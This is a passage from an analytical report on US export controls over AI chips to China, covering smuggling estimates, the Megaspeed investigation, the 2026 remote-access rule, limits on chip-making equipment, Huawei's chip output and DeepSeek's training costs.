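| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

The last two figures are running totals, so they would exceed the others even if smuggling had stayed level.

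SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources, but it has published some of the trade statistics behind its claim. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap may have an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server shipped to China through Malaysia is counted by China as an import from Taiwan and by Taiwan as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Legal sales of the H200 could widen the gap too, since those chips are made in Taiwan but go through the United States.

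Prices are better evidence. Servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips, about a fifth of what 1.5 gigawatts could run. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes, or data that outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis sells such data to subscribers, so it benefits from appearing to know what others have missed. That is a reason to treat the 1.5-gigawatt figure with caution, but not to dismiss it.

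Another comparison of trade figures provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Differences in bookkeeping could again explain part of the gap.

Prosecutors have more specific evidence, but only about the cases they have found. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state news agency Sputnik summarized an NBC report. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that could be 80,000 to 100,000 chips, or somewhat fewer because the total includes the rest of each server. If the charge is true, this one case equaled more than half of CNAS's central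 estimate for all of 2024. Some of the buyers were on American blacklists, including Chinese universities, according to Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026).

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's denial

Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, went in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was not in itself illegal, but US officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips on to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline linking Megaspeed's former chief executive,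 Alice Huang, to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. That month, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

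Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. American and Singaporean officials then inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department took over the criminal side of the case. She left Megaspeed that August, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore's government has said its inquiry into her is unrelated to espionage. A US indictment accuses the head of a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed of conspiring to divert servers to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*.

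Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang changed his position on chip smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged such smuggling to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

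Senator Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors, according to Hendrix's transcript. The May 2025 request for records does not by itself prove that a customer smuggled anything or that he knew his denial was false, but it does show that the government had already raised the question with his company around that time. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter.

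The government's conduct is also in dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had acted too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If he did, the government gave up some of its control over how much computing power China could get in order to protect its negotiations with Beijing.

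### How much of China's computing power leaked

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The 300,000 it drew from indictments and press reports equal roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million. Given that total, the smuggled share would be about 20 per cent under Epoch AI's low estimate and 57 per cent under its high one.

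Including chips that Chinese companies use abroad lowers the share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts them and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's central estimate would be about 24 per cent of that total. ChinaTalk thinks domestic and rented chips make up most of it.

The amount of computing power Chinese companies rent is harder to estimate, but the supply is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. It subtracts chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that offer no cloud service, and chips set aside for the leading American developers. That leaves about 9 million available to rent. If Chinese customers used a tenth of those, they would have 900,000, more than Epoch AI's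 central estimate for smuggling. Although the scandals have been about smuggling, renting may well have given Chinese companies more computing power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. Smuggled chips would add about three percentage points. So the controls probably limited how much AI China could run, despite serious leakage.

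Export controls did less to prevent the training of good models, because a developer needs only enough chips for its own training runs, however many the country has in total. By Epoch AI's central estimate, chips smuggled into China provided about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The smuggled chips were presumably spread among many buyers, which would have made them less useful for training than xAI's.

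### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's rule on remote access brought the law on renting chips much closer to the law on shipping them. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies in third countries from helping customers get around existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

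The rule regulates renting by regulating the delivery of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country, which means more than 12,000,000 TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the threshold is

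12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, it takes only 333 chips.

A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny compared with those that train leading models. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the unenforced 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of closed models. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power for experiments or a modest service without anyone needing a licence.

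The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites an operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The computer controls of the 1990s had no such provision and failed to stop people from combining many small machines. Unconnected sites still count separately. Training a large model across them is impractical, but they can run a finished model well because one user's question rarely depends on another's. The rule is therefore stricter on training than on inference, even though both are among its stated concerns.

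The rule applies even if the chips are already abroad. An operator that bought chips for a bank and later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer may need a licence for the change of use. As with satellites under ITAR, a foreign product needs no minimum share of American content to be covered.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chips because BIS can't stop shipments that have already arrived. It should work well on operators that want to expand, but less well on those content with the chips they have.

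Another part of the rule, aimed mainly at smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, which Stan says the suppliers must do monthly. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. As with the Diffusion Rule, much of the burden falls on customers in friendly countries.

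The rule seems to have affected supply within weeks, well before the 90-day deadline. According to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Reportedly, operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and banks have suspended loans for some projects. Moonshot, which a White House official accused of using banned chips for Kimi K3, is among the developers with the most to lose.

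### Chips inside the United States

Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. The new licence requirement does not apply, because a chip that an American supplier delivers to an American address has not been exported. China gets about the same amount of computing power whether the chips are in Texas or Malaysia. But the US government can more easily inspect or seize them in Texas, so a Chinese investor would be taking a considerable risk by putting them there.

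The House, but not the Senate, has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. The government would then no longer have to rely on its power over chip deliveries, and it might be able to restrict foreign use of chips that never leave the United States. A clear law would also help with a dispute over earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of those rentals, which many operators had believed were lawful because of BIS's own advice.

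### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are after they are sold. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Written assurances are the cheapest option, but the Toshiba case showed that they offer little protection when a company is willing to lie.

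The time a chip takes to reply to a server can rule out distant locations, though it can't give an exact address. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since a congested network could also cause it.

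The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calls the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but "never put anything in writing" (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The basic measurement is simple, so the difficulties probably lie in protecting the keys, updating chips already in use and running enough trusted servers.

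Opponents also fear that the requirement would cost American companies export sales. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to Congress in support of it, arguing that reliable checks would instead speed up licences and open new markets. Sputnik notes that all three firms develop location technology and would profit from the law.

Privacy is a more serious commercial problem than the cost of the checks. Some customers won't want an American company or the US government to know where their computers are, or will suspect that a chip that reports its location can do other things too. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Huawei could use a tracking requirement to promote its own chips in third countries, much as European manufacturers used the satellite rules to promote "ITAR-free" products.

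BIS would also need people to investigate suspicious results. If ten million chips had to report once a month and one in a thousand missed a report for an innocent reason, such as a repair, there would be 10,000 false alarms a month. The Commerce Department fell behind on far fewer inspections under the old computer controls, and chips can be moved while an inspector waits for a visa. Automatic checks could still help inspectors decide where to go first, and it would be easy to notice if a whole data centre stopped reporting.

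Even a perfect location check would make smuggling harder but would not detect rentals. A chip in Malaysia that is rented to a developer in Beijing would pass, because it is where its owner says it is. To find out who is using it, BIS has to rely on data centres to identify their customers honestly.

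## Chip-making equipment and China's own chips

Chinese developers who can't buy, smuggle or rent enough American chips can turn to Chinese ones, most of which Huawei designs. China's output of these chips depends on machines and memory that come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Controls on those goods limit the number and quality of the substitutes China can make for chips it can't import, but they don't keep any particular chip out of a Chinese data centre.

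A lithography machine that evades export controls matters more than a smuggled chip, because it can help make chips for decades. But governments should find the machines much easier to track than chips, because they weigh many tonnes, need constant maintenance, and are made by only a few companies.

### From lithography to a finished accelerator

An AI chip, or accelerator, combines logic dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and the HBM holds a model's weights and passes them to the logic. A factory builds the logic on a silicon wafer in dozens of layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light and etch away the unwanted parts. A memory company makes HBM by stacking thinned memory dies. Finally, a packaging company mounts the logic and memory side by side on a densely wired base.

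Lithography, the projection step, largely determines how small the transistors can be. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. A factory can still print fine patterns with them by splitting each pattern across several exposures, but each extra exposure takes more machine time and can introduce errors.

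The table shows where the main suppliers are. The last column follows Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's plans and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's own capability |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) for DUV only | Far behind; advanced machines unlikely before 2030 |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | At or near the level needed |
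| Making logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, at about half of TSMC's transistor density |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC, about two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Strong, with several large companies |

### Rules in three countries

The October 2022 rule required licences for American tools going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and for Americans who helped run those factories. The United States could do little alone because the most important machines are Dutch and Japanese. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands also limited exports of some DUV machines (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list the same year. In December 2024 BIS extended the American rules to more tools and, for the first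 time, to HBM.

The allies' rules remained looser than the American ones. American toolmakers may not service their machines in China's advanced factories, but ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service theirs, even machines they could no longer sell there. Many American restrictions also apply only to particular factories or companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers worry that Chinese companies buy tools for older factories and later move them to advanced ones. The sponsors quoted in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* complain that Beijing uses front companies to get around the company lists.

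### Stockpiles and a shell company

The best-documented leak involved finished dies. In 2024 Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. TSMC made these chips with machines that SMIC could not buy. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, unless BIS has approved the designer or the foundry can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome that presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the options now depend on where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based. This should make a similar arrangement harder to set up, though a foundry still has to find out who owns its customer.

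Chinese companies had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory before the export control on it took effect, and they built up about 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Smuggling has continued since then, but nobody knows how much memory has been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

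China can stockpile tools as well. It provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and machines delivered before a ban keep working afterward.

### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on how many chips Huawei could make with the memory from each source.

| Chip | Estimated number, 2026 | Memory |
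|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips, with about two fifths of the total computing power, therefore depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, each with far more computing power than one of Huawei's. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's output will be 23 million and Huawei's 880,000, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is only 6 per cent.

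The best Ascend chip, the 950DT, calculates about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but reads memory about as quickly. Like Nvidia's H20, it is better suited to inference than to training. It calculates more slowly partly because SMIC is limited to DUV lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use.

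Huawei can't easily compensate with bigger dies. Defects occur all over a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Suppose a factory gets 70 per cent working dies when making a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, it would get about 35 per cent at 400 square millimetres and 18 per cent at 665. This is probably why Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres between the 910C and the 950. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and plans systems of 8,192 chips. Communication between distant chips in such a system is slower, much as it was in the clusters of the 1990s.

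Chinese memory makers are expanding fast. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from under three-fold to nine-fold. With optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still under a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on both companies' plans, and Huawei has already sped up its own, as Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

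The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about Huawei in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000, since a hundred times that is 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia makes now. But Epoch AI's figures support the Council's warning that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. That many H200s would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China were all H200s and Nvidia delivered them, they would match Huawei's entire 2026 output and undo much of what the equipment controls achieve.

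### Horinger and DeepSeek's live traffic

Satellite images provide a partial check on these estimates. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) uses them to estimate how many chips Huawei is running at its site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much electricity the computers inside could use, and inferred which chips they contained from what Huawei was selling when each building opened. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000).

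That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their method can't identify the chips directly, and a country's largest site is an imperfect guide to its total capacity. But the gap is too large to be explained by errors in counting cooling units, and China has abundant electricity, so chips are the likelier constraint.

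*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) seems to conflict with this. It describes a site that the Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished and filled only with Chinese chips. The four AI buildings at Horinger can power 286 megawatts of computers. A full gigawatt would probably take several hundred thousand Ascend chips, a large part of a year's production. Z.ai has switched on only part of the site, and the report mentions clusters of about 10,000 chips.

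Chinese chips can nevertheless serve a popular model well. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median request got its first word in 277 milliseconds and then about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Most of the input was cached text that the system had already processed, which shortens the wait for the first word. DeepSeek also put its income at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. DeepSeek did not disclose how many chips it used or what share of its traffic they carried.

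Huawei's chips are scarce. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). That is half of all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Together, those 160,000 chips would have about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want to close the gap between American and allied rules with the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the bill would ban exports of certain DUV machines to anywhere in China and restrict five named Chinese companies by law. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which the United States would apply its own rules to allied companies.

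The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), an April version of the bill, gives allies 240 days. Officials would list "key chokepoint" equipment and consider whether China or another country of concern already makes comparable machines in high volume. Considering foreign production is a version of the old foreign availability test, applied before the control instead of after a refusal. American jurisdiction could extend to any foreign machine that has any American content or a chip presumably made using American technology. Since nearly every modern machine contains such chips, ASML could not avoid American jurisdiction by designing out American parts, the approach European satellite makers tried.

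The bill's limits on servicing would have the greatest immediate effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these engineers. But most of them are Chinese and could go to work for the factories. Chinese suppliers might also make some replacement parts, perhaps including the lasers in lithography machines. A slow decline in output therefore seems more likely than a sudden halt. ChinaTalk describes the bill as nearly permanent, though the April version expires after five years.

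The cost would fall mainly on allies. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch trade minister said his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), and Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Supporters have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, but Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

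### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales to China push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says much the same about chips. Both companies want the sales, but the effect they describe is real. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML or Samsung has little reason to buy a worse Chinese product, and without customers the Chinese supplier can't easily improve.

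But China would have built AI chips anyway. The government set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS put the company on the Entity List. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also points out that Chinese chip production began years before the AI boom.

Without the controls, though, TSMC would probably have kept making Huawei's chips. In 2020 it was making 5-nanometre phone chips for Huawei, among the most advanced in the world. BIS ended that trade the same year, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to do better than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of this decade. This is firmer evidence of delay than exists for the Soviet computer industry, because Huawei had access to the best factory and then lost it.

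The controls have probably made China's chip industry both more self-sufficient and less productive. SMIC and CXMT gained Huawei as a customer, though it would have preferred TSMC and Samsung. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026. But Huawei has fewer and worse chips to sell than it would have had with foreign suppliers.

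Sales since 2022 are weaker evidence that China is rapidly replacing foreign chips than they first appear. By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs, but many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, and much of its memory from South Korea. The 910C's success therefore shows how well Huawei got around the controls, and is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make. The 950 is a better test of Chinese factories, and half of this year's Ascends are a version without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

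More demand would not help Huawei much at the moment. It has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The shortage also weakens the case for selling China weaker Nvidia chips to hold Huawei back.

China is replacing American technology fastest in software, where export controls have the least effect. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the run failed even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. It has since published software that makes Ascend chips easier to use, which any other developer can download, just as anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

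Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines it needs. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. But Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack denser dies two years earlier.

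## DeepSeek and the measured lag of open-weight models

DeepSeek is now planning one of the largest clusters of Huawei chips, but it became known for models trained on Nvidia chips. In December 2024 it published the weights of V3, a general-purpose language model, and in January 2025 those of R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason step by step before answering. On 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion, partly because investors thought that good models might need far fewer chips. If so, export controls on chips would matter less.

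### What V3 cost

According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

That figure covers only the model's final training. DeepSeek itself said that it excludes all the earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries, and a newcomer could not have repeated the work for that sum. Just buying 2,048 such chips, at $25,000 to $30,000 each, would have cost $51 million to $61 million.

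The number of chip-hours is believable, though. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights in use times the number of tokens in the training data. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, because a small routing network picks a few specialised parts of the model and leaves the rest idle. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

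6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Epoch AI gives the same estimate. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, it equals about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, a third of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

DeepSeek had also found a way to train a good model with less computing power than other good models took. Meta had used about eleven times as many operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model it published five months before V3, but V3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index of model ability (132 against 128). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found V3 nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older.

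### Two readings of January 2025

Many people concluded that the controls had failed, because a company that could not buy the best American chips had built a model within months of the best American ones and given it away. If weaker chips and clever engineering were enough, keeping stronger chips from China would achieve little.

Defenders of the controls replied that V3 had hardly tested them. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until October 2023, and it calculates as fast as the H100. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. Since chips last for years, a ban affects a developer only once it needs more chips than it already has. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had little reason to make American policy look effective, but he told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather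 than money.

The claim that DeepSeek had caught up also relied heavily on exam-style tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later gave R1 and newer models the same tests. On a general knowledge test, R1 scored 87.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8. On a test of fixing real faults in software, R1 scored 25 per cent and GPT-5 scored 63. GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so some gap was to be expected, but the gap was much larger on the software test than on the knowledge test.

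DeepSeek's later work fits the second reading better. V4 Pro, its next big model, appeared in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. Epoch AI estimates that it took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about three times as many as V3 but less than half as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years before. Moonshot and Z.ai used fewer still for the models they published around the turn of the year. These figures suggest a shortage of chips, as does DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips after it tried and failed to train on Huawei's. They don't prove one, because OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, used only 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for an open-weight model of its own. Some developers may simply want models that are cheap to train and run.

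### Why better methods help the leader too

Even if DeepSeek's methods were far better than anyone else's, chips would not necessarily matter less. A year before V3, Pilz, Heim and Brown explained why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). In their model, chip prices determine how many operations a developer's money buys, and training methods determine how much performance those operations produce. When chips get cheaper or methods improve, a given level of performance costs less and more people can afford it, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements also let developers reach higher performance on the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

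Suppose a very rich company, a smaller company and a hobbyist all train models. As efficiency improves, the rich company reaches a new ability first, then the smaller company, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the rich company has moved on to something better. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers, who had many more chips, could use them too.

This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the improvements at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap, but publishing weights narrows it.

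The lead also shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power adds almost nothing to that task. AI performance is probably far from a ceiling in most of the areas governments worry about, such as hacking or weapons research. But an attacker may need only a fixed level of ability for a particular job, and then someone else's better model doesn't help the victim much.

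### A formula for the lag

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how long a follower should take to match the leader's earlier models. Let effective compute mean the operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows *G*-fold a year and that the follower always has 1/*r* of it. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *r*-fold. If that takes *L* years, then

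*G*<sup>*L*</sup> = *r*, so *L* = ln *r* / ln *G*.

If a developer has a tenth of the leader's effective compute (*r* = 10) and effective compute grows tenfold a year (*G* = 10), the lag is one year. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the operations in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, doubling every six months, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives tenfold growth. These estimates are old, and the second is from a different kind of AI, so the formula is only an illustration. The table shows the lag in months for other values.

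| Leader's advantage (*r*) | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 times | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| 30 times | 25 | 18 | 12 |

If compute grows tenfold a year, halving the follower's compute adds only about three and a half months to its lag (ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.3 years), however far behind it already was. The government would have to halve that compute again to add the same delay. Faster progress also shortens the lag without bringing the follower any closer in ability, because the leader passed each level more recently. The lag in months may therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays constant or even grows.

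### What people have measured

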